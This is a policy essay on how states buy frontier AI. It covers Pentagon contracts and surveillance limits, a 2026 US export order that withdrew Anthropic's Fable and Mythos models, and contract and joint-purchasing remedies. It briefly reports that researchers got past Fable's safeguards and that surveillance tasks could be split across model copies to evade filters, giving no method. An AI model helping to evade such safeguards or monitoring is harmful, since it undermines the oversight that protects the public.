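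Another dispute is whether later changes in law or policy could loosen OpenAI's contract. OpenAI says they can't, because the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today". Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) quotes an expert who found nothing in the published text to stop the Pentagon from changing its policies. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* adds that the department can rewrite many of the relevant rules itself. The published text supports OpenAI better on weapons, where it cites a directive by its date, than on surveillance, where it mentions only "applicable" directives. An unpublished clause might settle the question.

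OpenAI has a better argument about enforcement. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance was clearer, but the company had no way to notice if the Pentagon broke it. OpenAI's filters might block a suspicious request, its staff might see a pattern, and it could end the contract. Understanding AI doubts that this would stop a determined government, which could divide the work among many copies of a model so that none of them saw the whole task. It also thinks OpenAI's engineers would hesitate to expose a classified programme because doing so could damage their careers and get them into legal trouble.

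The technical arrangements also fit poorly with the Pentagon's stated fears. The Pentagon said that Anthropic might alter a model during an operation, which Anthropic could not do, and then signed with OpenAI, which keeps updating the filters between soldiers and its model. The Pentagon could reply that it was worried about how Anthropic would train its next model and that it trusted OpenAI more, but this reply would rest on trust rather than on a technical difference.

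It is also unclear why the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's clause on commercially bought data within days of rejecting Anthropic's terms. The talks with Anthropic failed over the analysis of bulk data on Americans, according to an Atlantic report cited by Understanding AI. Michael said Anthropic's version was so broad that it would have stopped staff from looking people up on LinkedIn. If he is right, the dispute was partly about drafting, and more time might have resolved it.

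### Who should decide?

Hegseth holds that an elected government should decide, within the law, how its armed forces use what they buy. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. A military that buys from dozens of companies can't plan an operation around each one's ethics, and a supplier could object at a critical moment. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If that is what they meant, he was right to object. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms.

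Anthropic holds that a supplier may refuse to sell its product for some purposes, even lawful ones. Several drug companies, for example, refuse to supply American prisons with drugs for executions, and states have had to find other suppliers or methods. A developer also knows things about its product that a general may not, such as how often the product mistakes one object for another, so its refusal can be a warning as well as a moral objection.

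These principles conflict less than the argument in February suggested. A government can decide on a lawful use, one company can decline to help, and the government can buy from another. Amodei accepted this when he offered to help the Pentagon switch, and the California court did too when it said the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier. The principles do conflict if the government punishes the company for declining, or if no other company can do the job.

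Other companies could supply the Pentagon, which makes its punishment of Anthropic hard to justify. Hegseth would have had a better case if Anthropic had been the only capable supplier, because its refusal would then have overruled an elected government. The Defense Production Act already covers something like that situation, but lawyers disagree about whether the government could use it to force a company to change its terms.

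Competition also limits what a refusal can achieve, because the surveillance that Anthropic declined to support could go ahead with another company's model. An open-weight model would be enough for many surveillance tasks. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that governments will prefer open-weight models because no supplier can withdraw them.

### When the terms are secret

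Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told Axios that "regulating by contract" gives enormous power to the agency that negotiates the contract. The Pentagon's terms with AI companies now regulate some surveillance, as a law would. Congress didn't vote on them, and the public has seen only the clauses that OpenAI chose to publish.

Members of Congress can ask for classified briefings but, like the Maltese MP offered a confidential reading, they can't repeat what they learn. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the intelligence committee, publicly asked the director of national intelligence whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. The director said it did not, "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was false but could not say so, and the public learned of the collection only when Snowden leaked it three months later.

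The courts could examine the Anthropic dispute because the government had harmed a company that knew about the harm and could afford to sue. As a result, Michael's memo and many of the emails became public. Someone on a secret list of protesters would find it much harder to bring a case. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government was likely to have intercepted their communications.

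Amodei has said that limiting domestic surveillance is Congress's job in the long run. The House passed a bill in 2024 to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate never voted on it. Such a law would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used, including an open-weight model with no supplier to object to how it was used.

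## The withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, including customers in countries whose governments had signed agreements with it.

Those agreements could not have kept the models running. If a French ministry had held a binding contract for uninterrupted access to Fable, the department's letter would have forced Anthropic to break either the contract or American law. Any company would break the contract, because doing so might cost it money, while a wilful breach of US export controls can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for the individuals responsible, up to 20 years in prison.

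### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that look for security flaws in order to fix them, could use it.

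The letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. Washington time on the Friday. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter contained no details of the security concern. The licence requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check each customer's nationality, so it shut the models down for all customers that evening. Its older models stayed available.

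| Date | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Release | The public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | First letter, then shutdown | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Second letter, with exemptions | No customers | More than 100 American companies and agencies |
| 30 June | Commerce ends the order | No customers until the next day | Approved American organisations |
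| 1 July | Fable returns | The public, worldwide | Approved American organisations, with foreign partners still waiting |

Published accounts differ on small points. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) puts the shutdown a day after the order, probably because the letter arrived late on Friday night, London time. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) dates the second letter one week after the first, but the gap was two weeks. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes both models as back with their usual users on 1 July. That was true of Fable, but Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over Mythos's foreign partners.

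The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said the method exposed only routine abilities, which several weaker models also had. It nonetheless trained a new filter that blocks the method more than 99% of the time, though the filter also refuses harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic says CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong.

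Lutnick ended the order conditionally, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the US government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the government (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He said his department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company failed to keep its commitments.

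### A private letter

The Commerce Department usually controls exports by publishing lists of the goods, buyers and countries that need a licence. It can also send an "is-informed" letter to a single company, telling it that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. The department doesn't have to consult anybody or publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before making a public rule. In this case the public learned of the letter from Anthropic, and Bloomberg published the text four days later.

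Lutnick cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which permits interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. He also cited a regulation that lets the department require a licence when goods might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give some factual support to the worry about foreign military intelligence. But the regulation concerns a short list of countries, which makes it an odd basis for an order that also covered civilians in the UK. The firm says the department has never before used these grounds against all foreigners worldwide.

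### Is an answer an export?

When someone in Paris asks Fable a question, the model may run on a computer in Virginia, so that only text crosses the Atlantic. Sending the model's parameters to Paris would probably be an export, because whoever held them could run the model. The order depended on sending an answer also being an export, which is much less clear.

American law treats some events inside the United States as exports. If a company in California hands controlled technology to a French engineer, that is a "deemed export" to France, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points to a 2016 rule in which the department said that potential access is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. A Fable user never sees the parameters, the design or the source code.

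The department's earlier advice also makes the order hard to defend. In opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the department advised that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress has been considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, and the bill would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

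The department could reply that a model's answers can transfer its abilities abroad. In distillation, a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. Harvard Law Review counters that the export rules exclude object code from deemed exports, even though an engineer with enough time can reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the form a computer runs. If that risk doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the risk of distillation should make providing an answer one. The comparison is less convincing if distillation is much cheaper than reverse engineering, but that would justify stopping only people who send millions of questions, and the order was not limited to them.

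The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that an individual answer might instead count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item, such as a restricted machine part. This avoids the argument about release, since the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter named the models and barred foreigners from getting any answer, including help with a spreadsheet.

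Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, arguing that the order went beyond the department's powers. A week later the order was no longer in effect, so the court may never decide whether the department had the power to issue it. The department can therefore rely on the same legal theory again.

### What governments abroad lost

*The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. The practical damage was probably small, because Fable had been on sale for three days, too short a time for a hospital to become dependent on it, and Anthropic's older models still worked. No public service is known to have failed.

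Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that some businesses had to stop in the middle of their work. They add that customers who used the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same moment, because the duty to comply fell on Anthropic. A ministry that rented Fable from a cloud company was therefore no better protected than one that bought it directly from Anthropic.

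The loss of Mythos could have been more serious, since its users were defending computer systems. The best-known case is ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, though press reports disagree about what it lost. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists ENISA and NATO among the organisations that the order cut off. But ENISA had only been offered access, and an official confirmed in early June that it was not yet active, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that ENISA and Anthropic were still discussing secure arrangements. It is unclear whether NATO was already using Mythos.

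ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, three months after the offer. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* attributes the wait partly to long negotiations over the scope of access, so the order explains only part of the delay.

Britain had a closer relationship with Anthropic than the EU did. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested both models before their release. When asked whether the US would lift the restrictions if Anthropic fixed the problem, she said the British government was "in touch" with the Americans and that it was not for her to discuss their export decisions.

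Downing Street spent the weekend lobbying for an exemption, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cites a Telegraph source who said there was "zero chance" of special treatment. American officials indicated that they were more likely to lift the restrictions for everyone, as they later did for Fable. The EU also appealed to the White House, since Anthropic had no power to restore the service.

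### No notice, no priority and no remedy

Britain, Australia and Rwanda had all signed memoranda with Anthropic before June. There is no evidence that any of these agreements gave a government advance notice, priority access or a remedy. The British and Australian texts are non-binding and have no clause on withdrawing a model. Only summaries of Rwanda's memorandum are public, so it might contain such a clause, but neither side has mentioned one.

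Anthropic could hardly have given notice of the withdrawal, because it got almost none itself. A peer in the Lords debate said it had less than 90 minutes to comply. Priority would have been possible, since the US government began restoring access to Mythos for chosen organisations after two weeks, but every organisation on the first list was American. Britain had to wait, even though it had the oldest of the memoranda and its institute had helped to test the models.

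Woodward and Rogoyski say that businesses and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy either. A better contract might have given them a refund or a replacement model, although suppliers often insist on a clause that excuses them when the law forbids them to deliver.

The June order largely confirms the prediction from the Starlink case that client states would have little say over access in a crisis. But this time the developer had little say either. Elon Musk made his own decisions about Starlink coverage near Crimea, whereas Anthropic obeyed an order it publicly opposed.

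### Allied anger and the case for the order

The G7 leaders met in France five days after the shutdown. President Emmanuel Macron, the host, said he had forcefully urged the United States not to keep the most advanced AI to itself. He warned that American AI companies could lose value if they switched off access like a light, and he called the order "strictly nationalist", according to SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI*. He also said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models.

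The European Commission raised a similar objection. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier acknowledged the cybersecurity risks but said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). He also challenged anyone to find a more trusted partner than Europe (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI takes centre stage at G7*). French politicians demanded more support for Mistral, the French AI developer. In the United States, Kerry (2026) argued in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* that the order undercut Trump's own policy of getting other countries to build on American AI.

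There is a reasonable case for the order as a safety measure. Anthropic had said that Mythos was too dangerous to release widely, and Fable was the same model behind safeguards. When the government heard that someone had got past those safeguards, it could not yet know how serious the problem was. It had no law for stopping the sale of an unsafe model, so it used one for stopping exports. *The Anthropic episode*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, takes this view, calling the order a contested safety intervention through the wrong instrument. It adds that the order is a poor example of an anti-European "kill switch", because the models were just as unavailable in America as in France.

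A British peer made much the same argument in the Lords and saw no hidden agenda. Another said that the AI Security Institute had found ways around the safeguards before the launch and that Anthropic released the models anyway. The minister confirmed the testing but not the alleged findings. If the allegation is true, the government had more reason to act than Anthropic's statements suggest, although the company has always said that no safeguard is perfect. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus was less sympathetic. He argued that a company that keeps presenting its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

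Nationality is a bad test of who will misuse a model. The order as written would have let an American criminal keep using Fable while cutting off a Canadian hospital. Anthropic withdrew the models in the United States only because it could not tell which of its customers were foreign. With better records, it could have complied by cutting off foreigners alone. The IAPP is probably right that officials did not set out to hurt Europe, but under the law they chose, Europeans would then have lost access while Americans kept it.

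Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic again. Just Security found it unclear why the department had singled out one company, and Anthropic said that models from OpenAI and others could do what had alarmed officials. The government also limited OpenAI's next release within two weeks, which counts against this suspicion, although it made a request to OpenAI before launch and had given Anthropic an order after launch.

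Anthropic does not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but it wants a process set out in law, with clear technical standards. Such a process could also have protected client states, for example by covering all users equally or by requiring the government to publish its reasons.

### Lists of approved customers

The June order came out of a wider change in American policy. On 2 June, Trump had signed the executive order on voluntary early access for the government. According to Chatham House, a national security memorandum of 5 June ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that restrict how the government uses their technology. Some experts read this as a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The memorandum gives developers another reason to avoid an argument with the White House, although neither document restricts foreign customers.

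On 26 June, the day of the Mythos exemptions, OpenAI announced that its GPT-5.6 models would go first to a small group of trusted partners. It limited the release at the government's request, so customers had no order to challenge in court. It also gave the government the partners' names. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

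Anthropic's promises after the shutdown also favour the United States. The company offered American officials earlier access to important models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, computing power for research, and prompt warnings about serious misuse. It hoped this might become a template for global coordination, but it made no matching offer to other governments.

*The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-July the partner lists for both Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme, needed White House approval. The article relies on a CNBC report with two unnamed sources, and the White House says participation is voluntary. These accounts could both be true in a sense, because a company may be free to refuse but has known since June that the Commerce Department can stop its foreign sales in an evening.

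By then, companies and policy groups had begun to complain that the process was opaque. Whitford (2026), in *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US*, also noted an apparent lack of coordination between civilian and intelligence agencies. A foreign government that wanted a place on one of these lists would have had trouble finding out whom to ask or what the criteria were.

Access abroad had improved only partly by the autumn. Glasswing grew to about 200 organisations, including ENISA and NATO. But Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first letting Britain's AI Security Institute test it, although American organisations had done so. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time the company had left the institute out. ENISA did not get version 5.1 either.

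Nobody has confirmed the reason. British officials told the Financial Times that they saw a wider protectionist shift among American companies. They may be right, but one model is weak evidence, and OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra only a week earlier. Anthropic may have acted on government instructions, on a guess about what the government wanted, or for reasons of its own, and the British government can't tell which from the memorandum. The memorandum did not oblige the company to offer the model or to explain its decision.

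The Commerce Department is not known to have sent another letter like the one of 12 June, but it normally keeps such letters private, so others may exist.

### Is access a revocable privilege?

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to frontier models is now a privilege that the producing state grants and can withdraw in days, without notice or regard to alliances. They draw on "weaponised interdependence", a theory that the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman set out in 2019. Farrell and Newman argue that many global networks run through a few hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off (the chokepoint effect) or watch what passes through (the panopticon effect). Their examples include the system banks use to send each other payment messages.

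The June order was clearly a chokepoint, and there are signs of a panopticon too. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to defeat the safeguards, and it has promised to report malicious activity to the US government. A foreign ministry's questions to the model could therefore stay on an American company's servers for a month, where an American court could order their disclosure. This doesn't show that anyone in Washington reads them.

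The theory fits less well in other respects. Farrell and Newman were writing about coercion, in which a state cuts others off to make them do something, and the United States demanded nothing from foreign governments in June. Fable was also easier to replace than a payment network. A bank can't leave such a network on its own because every other bank uses it, but Fable's customers could switch that night to an older Claude model or one of OpenAI's. Washington would have a comparable chokepoint only if it restricted all the leading American developers at once.

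Selective access could become more coercive than a general ban. According to Chatham House, there were attempts at the G7 to negotiate a scheme that would give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models. Once a list of trusted partners exists, the United States can ask for something in return for a place on it. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted limits on its dealings with China in exchange for chips.

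The claim about privilege is therefore right about the newest models but too broad for AI in general. Older models stayed available throughout, and nobody could switch off an open-weight model that a government was already running. Withdrawing access also has drawbacks for the United States. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors had to consider that the government might turn off the company's best products again. That pressure may help explain why the order lasted only 18 days, but it protects foreign customers only while their interests match those of shareholders.

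Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation. The United States opened GPS to the world but deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000, and it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived its own system, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. American promises did not stop them. In 2007 Washington announced that its next satellites would lack the feature it had used to degrade the civilian signal, but later that year EU governments still agreed to pay for Galileo with public money.

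The comparison with satellite navigation explains why allies want an alternative even if they think the June order was a mistake, but it is a poor guide to whether they can build one. A navigation system has a fairly fixed goal, and a satellite that locates a ship to within a few metres is still useful ten years later. The standard for frontier AI keeps rising. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of training a frontier model has multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016. If that continued, a country that spent €1 billion to match today's best model would have to spend nearly €14 billion to match the best model three years from now.

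Staying a little behind is much cheaper. By another estimate they cite, better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so matching today's model would take an eighth as much in two years. A model two years behind would do for drafting letters or sorting applications, but it is riskier for cyber defence, where an attacker may have a newer one. In July the British and American testing bodies tested whether Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, could attack a simulated company network. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models, with their safeguards off, did so in six or seven.

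An open-weight fallback can also become harder to get. According to reports in July, the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and China could stop its companies from releasing future ones. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of a model's parameters, along with the machines and staff to run them. Receivers that combine GPS with Galileo already have a similar backup, so their owners notice little if one signal disappears.

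## Contract terms and joint purchasing

Many of the problems in these cases were ordinary. Malta kept its agreement secret, OpenAI reported a break-in to a public inbox, and British MPs heard no plan for replacing Palantir. Better contracts and rules could have prevented much of this, some of them at very little cost, though no contract can override an American export order.

### Publishing the agreement

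The easiest reform is to publish the signed text, the price and every later contract, noting any memorandum that led to it. Many countries already require some of this, but governments can easily neglect a duty that carries no penalty. Britain's Ministry of Defence missed its deadline for publishing the Palantir contract by more than six months, and the contract stayed valid. In Slovakia, most contracts that involve public money take effect only on the day after they appear online, and they lapse if they stay unpublished for three months, so the supplier has its own reason to press the ministry to publish. The Slovak rule would probably not cover a memorandum like Chile's, which involves no money, so a government would have to extend it to include such agreements.

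Suppliers have a reasonable argument for keeping prices secret, because publishing them can weaken competition. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual companies charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping that buyers would bargain harder. Prices rose by 15–20% within a year. The economists Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard concluded that the published figures had helped the few sellers avoid undercutting each other. Only a handful of companies sell frontier models, so publishing what governments pay could also raise prices. A reasonable compromise is to publish the text of each contract at once and the price a year later.

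Public registers of algorithms can show people where a government uses AI, which published contracts don't. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened registers in 2020, and the Netherlands opened a national one in 2022. British central departments must publish records of tools that influence decisions about people or deal directly with the public, but an office assistant like the Ministry of Justice's ChatGPT could fall outside that definition.

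American agencies publish lists of their AI uses, excluding military and intelligence ones. The lists contained 2,133 uses at the start of 2025. Hickok (2026) reported in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that the government missed its November 2025 deadline for the next list and that a complete one was still missing in March. The public knew little about the language models beyond their names. An official could add a link from each entry to its contract in minutes, though this still wouldn't show whether the system worked.

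### What American and European buyers can already demand

The Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, sets rules for how American federal agencies buy AI. It covers contracts put out to tender since the end of September 2025, but exempts intelligence agencies and national security systems. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are voluntary terms that a public body can attach to a contract. They follow the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide who gets public benefits. Those requirements are not yet in force.

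| Subject | Office of Management and Budget memorandum | European Commission clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Government data | No training of commercial models on non-public data without the agency's consent | Use only for the contract, unless an annex allows more |
| Leaving | Terms on portability, handover of knowledge, and rights to code made under the contract | Data back in a common format that the buyer chooses; logs at the end |
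| Testing | Regular tests on the agency's own data, which the supplier should not see | Tests before delivery, with accuracy levels left blank |
| New versions | Encouragement to require a return to the old version if the new one fails | New assessment after a substantial change |
| Audit | Access for independent evaluation; agencies free to share results internally | One audit a year or after a substantial change; buyer may publish the conclusions |
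| Notice before retirement | None | None |
| Continuity | A process for keeping necessary components available, with no required fallback | A mention of "security of supply", with no detail |
| Harm from wrong answers | No rule on liability | No rule on liability; indemnities cover only intellectual property, data protection and similar rights |

The American rule on test data is especially useful. An agency can keep a set of past cases with known answers and run every new version or rival product on it. The set has to be fairly large. Suppose one model gets 92% of 400 benefit cases right and another gets 90%. If their mistakes are unrelated, chance alone typically shifts the gap by about two percentage points, so the agency can't tell which is better. With 4,000 cases, the typical shift falls to about 0.6 points, and a two-point gap is convincing evidence that the first model is better.

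If an official needs 15 minutes to check each answer, 4,000 test cases take 1,000 hours, or about seven months of one person's work. The office can reuse the cases with any supplier, whereas prompts written for one model may need rewriting for the next. The office has to keep the cases private, because a developer could train on published ones, but it can publish the scores.

Neither document requires notice before a developer retires a model. Anthropic's standard policy as of 2025 was to give at least 60 days' notice. An office that took six months to check the old model would need longer and could ask for a year. The developer would then have to keep chips available for an old model with few users, so it would probably charge extra or refuse.

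M-25-22 also lists pricing practices that agencies can reward when comparing bids, including public prices and no minimum spend. AWS's British discounts involve committed spending, so they would rate poorly against these criteria.

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a procurement law scholar, calls the EU clauses "primarily an empty regulatory shell". His *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* argues that few public buyers have the skill to fill in the blank annexes, so most will accept what the supplier proposes. He is right about the accuracy terms, where the annex contains only an instruction to describe the levels. But the clauses on audits and returning data are more complete, and a small agency could use them almost as they stand.

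A contract for a government chatbot might not include even those clauses. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* include a light version for systems that are not high-risk, which probably covers most office assistants. Sanchez-Graells noted that the light version had no standard clause on audits when it first appeared.

### Two suppliers and a model in reserve

In August 2026 Woodward and Rogoyski proposed that a state buy from at least two suppliers, keep an open-weight model in reserve and seek guarantees of access from the governments of producing countries. The state would also share computing with other states, train its own specialists and keep up ordinary cybersecurity.

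They would prefer the two suppliers to be in different producer states, meaning the United States and China. Few NATO members would trust a Chinese company with government work, so in practice many would choose two American ones. That would protect them if one company failed or raised its prices, but not if the United States imposed a wider ban. Each ministry would also have to build and maintain connections to two products.

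The open-weight reserve protects against an American ban, but running it takes a lot of hardware. The developer of Kimi K3 recommends at least 64 AI chips. At a guess of $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, 64 chips would cost $3.2 million before electricity and staff. A large ministry would need several such sets. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that national infrastructure for running models would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Testing and skilled staff would add tens of millions a year.

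In a hypothetical ministry with 50,000 staff, each person loses an hour of work, worth €40, for every day without an AI assistant. An outage therefore costs the ministry €2 million a day. Fable was unavailable for 12 working days in June, which would have cost the ministry €24 million. A reserve system costing €6 million a year would pay for itself if it covered one such outage every four years.

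But if the staff could have moved to an older Claude model within a day, the reserve would have saved only €2 million. The case for a reserve is therefore strongest for work that can't stop, such as paying benefits or defending networks, and fairly weak for officials' chatbots. Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend regularly testing the switch to the reserve. An office that moves real cases to it for a day might discover, before an emergency, that half its software lacks the right permissions.

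I expect the guarantee between governments to be the hardest layer to obtain. Woodward and Rogoyski want published criteria for restrictions, consultation before they are imposed, remedies, and exemptions for allies.

The Netherlands has something to offer in return because it is home to ASML, which makes essential chipmaking machines, but most client states have nothing comparable. Assurances of continued access to a model are admittedly never fully credible, and no court could force Washington to restore one. An assurance could still have some value if the client state received compensation when it was broken.

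The paper acknowledges that it generalises from one withdrawal and that its cost estimates are rough. It argues that money spent on basic cybersecurity almost certainly buys a poor state more protection today than money spent on training models.

### France and Mistral

France's armed forces ministry gave the domestic developer Mistral a three-year framework agreement in December 2025, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*. The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026) reports that the agreement also covers public bodies such as the atomic energy commission (CEA). In June the CEA (2026) renewed its own agreement with Mistral for Maïa, an experimental AI platform for its 22,000 staff.

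On 15 June, three days after Washington's order against Anthropic, French Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced €655 million for AI. *France to spend €655m on AI and a single chatbot* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the plan includes one "sovereign" assistant for about a million state employees. The state is also barring its staff from tools like ChatGPT and requiring a French model, according to *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (Imperatrice, 2026).

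Preparations for this were already under way, although the timing makes it look like a reply to Washington. The Ministère de l'Économie (2025) had described a shared trial in which ministries would record what officials needed, to guide purchases from mid-2026. Recording needs before buying is sensible, and it resembles Estonia's decision to define a good tutor before choosing a product.

A French company running its model on French machines is well protected from an American order to stop. Public bodies could get this protection without building a data centre. LeMagIT's *PaaS IA souveraine* (2026) describes a plan by the French cloud company Numspot to offer Mistral's models on a service built to the SecNumCloud standard. La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026) points out that the chips are still American. Chips already installed would keep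 working, but France could have trouble replacing them. Mistral will also depend on an American customer, because Microsoft has agreed to use part of Mistral's European computing capacity in a deal worth several billion dollars.

This independence may leave France with a worse assistant, because Mistral's models probably trail the best American ones. Barring ChatGPT also weakens the state's bargaining position with whichever French company supplies the assistant. The state could protect itself by insisting on the right to keep and run the model after the contract ends.

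For Malta or Estonia, Mistral would be another foreign supplier. EU law makes it harder for France than for the United States to cut them off, but doesn't remove the risk. In March 2020 France requisitioned face masks, including stocks that a Swedish company had meant for Italy and Spain.

### Buying together

Small states already buy other goods together. The Eastern Caribbean states that resisted Cable & Wireless have pooled their purchases of medicines since the 1980s, and their purchasing service found in surveys that the joint prices were more than a third lower than those members paid when buying separately.

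The clearest examples of joint purchasing in AI involve computing. The EU and its members buy supercomputers jointly, including one in Finland that the Nordic countries, Estonia and others helped to pay for. GÉANT, which connects Europe's research networks, has negotiated cloud contracts that universities in about 40 countries can use. These contracts are a close precedent for buying model licences, because each university orders what it needs on shared terms. ASEAN's 2024 guide to AI governance and the African Union's AI strategy of the same year promote common approaches, but neither is a purchasing scheme.

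Singapore and Rwanda recommended pooling to other countries in their *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024), written for a forum of 108 countries. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) describes the playbook's advice as forming coalitions that combine demand and talent. In 2026 Singapore and Rwanda signed separate agreements with Anthropic.

A group of countries would be a bigger customer. If one in ten Estonians got a licence costing €100 a year, Estonia would spend about €14 million. The eight Nordic and Baltic countries together would spend about €340 million on the same terms. But they would first have to agree on languages, school rules and data protection, and a developer could tempt one of them away with a better offer or the chance to be first. A larger order also would not prevent an export ban.

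Sharing the work around a purchase would be easier than buying jointly. Eight governments could use the same contract template, security tests and yearly audit, while each chose its own supplier. They could also ask together for a year's notice before a model is retired. Meeting a joint request would cost the developer less per customer.

Oil offers some evidence that countries do much better acting together than alone. When Iran nationalised its British-run oil industry in 1951, the big oil companies boycotted Iranian oil and pumped more elsewhere. Iran's exports almost stopped, and a coup backed by Britain and the United States removed its prime minister in 1953. In 1960 Iran and four other producers founded OPEC, but joint action took 13 years and a tight oil market to succeed. In the three months to January 1974, OPEC's Gulf members raised the official price almost fourfold.

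OPEC's members owned oil that the companies needed, whereas client states are mostly buyers. Yew and colleagues acknowledge this difference but argue that AI companies also extract resources, such as data, from their customers. The oil importers may be a better precedent. In 1974 they founded the International Energy Agency, whose members must now hold stocks equal to 90 days of net imports and have a plan for sharing oil in an emergency. Client states could similarly store open-weight models and agree to lend computing power to a member that lost access. Unlike oil, the stored models would need regular replacement because they would fall behind newer ones.

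### Who answers when something goes wrong

The oil producers also found that legal control was of limited use without expertise. Yew and colleagues describe how contracts in the 1970s gave them more formal authority, but many still couldn't examine what the companies were doing. An audit clause could fail in the same way. The EU version lets a public body interview the supplier's staff and visit its sites. But the buyer has to pay the auditor, and a small agency may have nobody who understands the answers, which is another reason to share audits.

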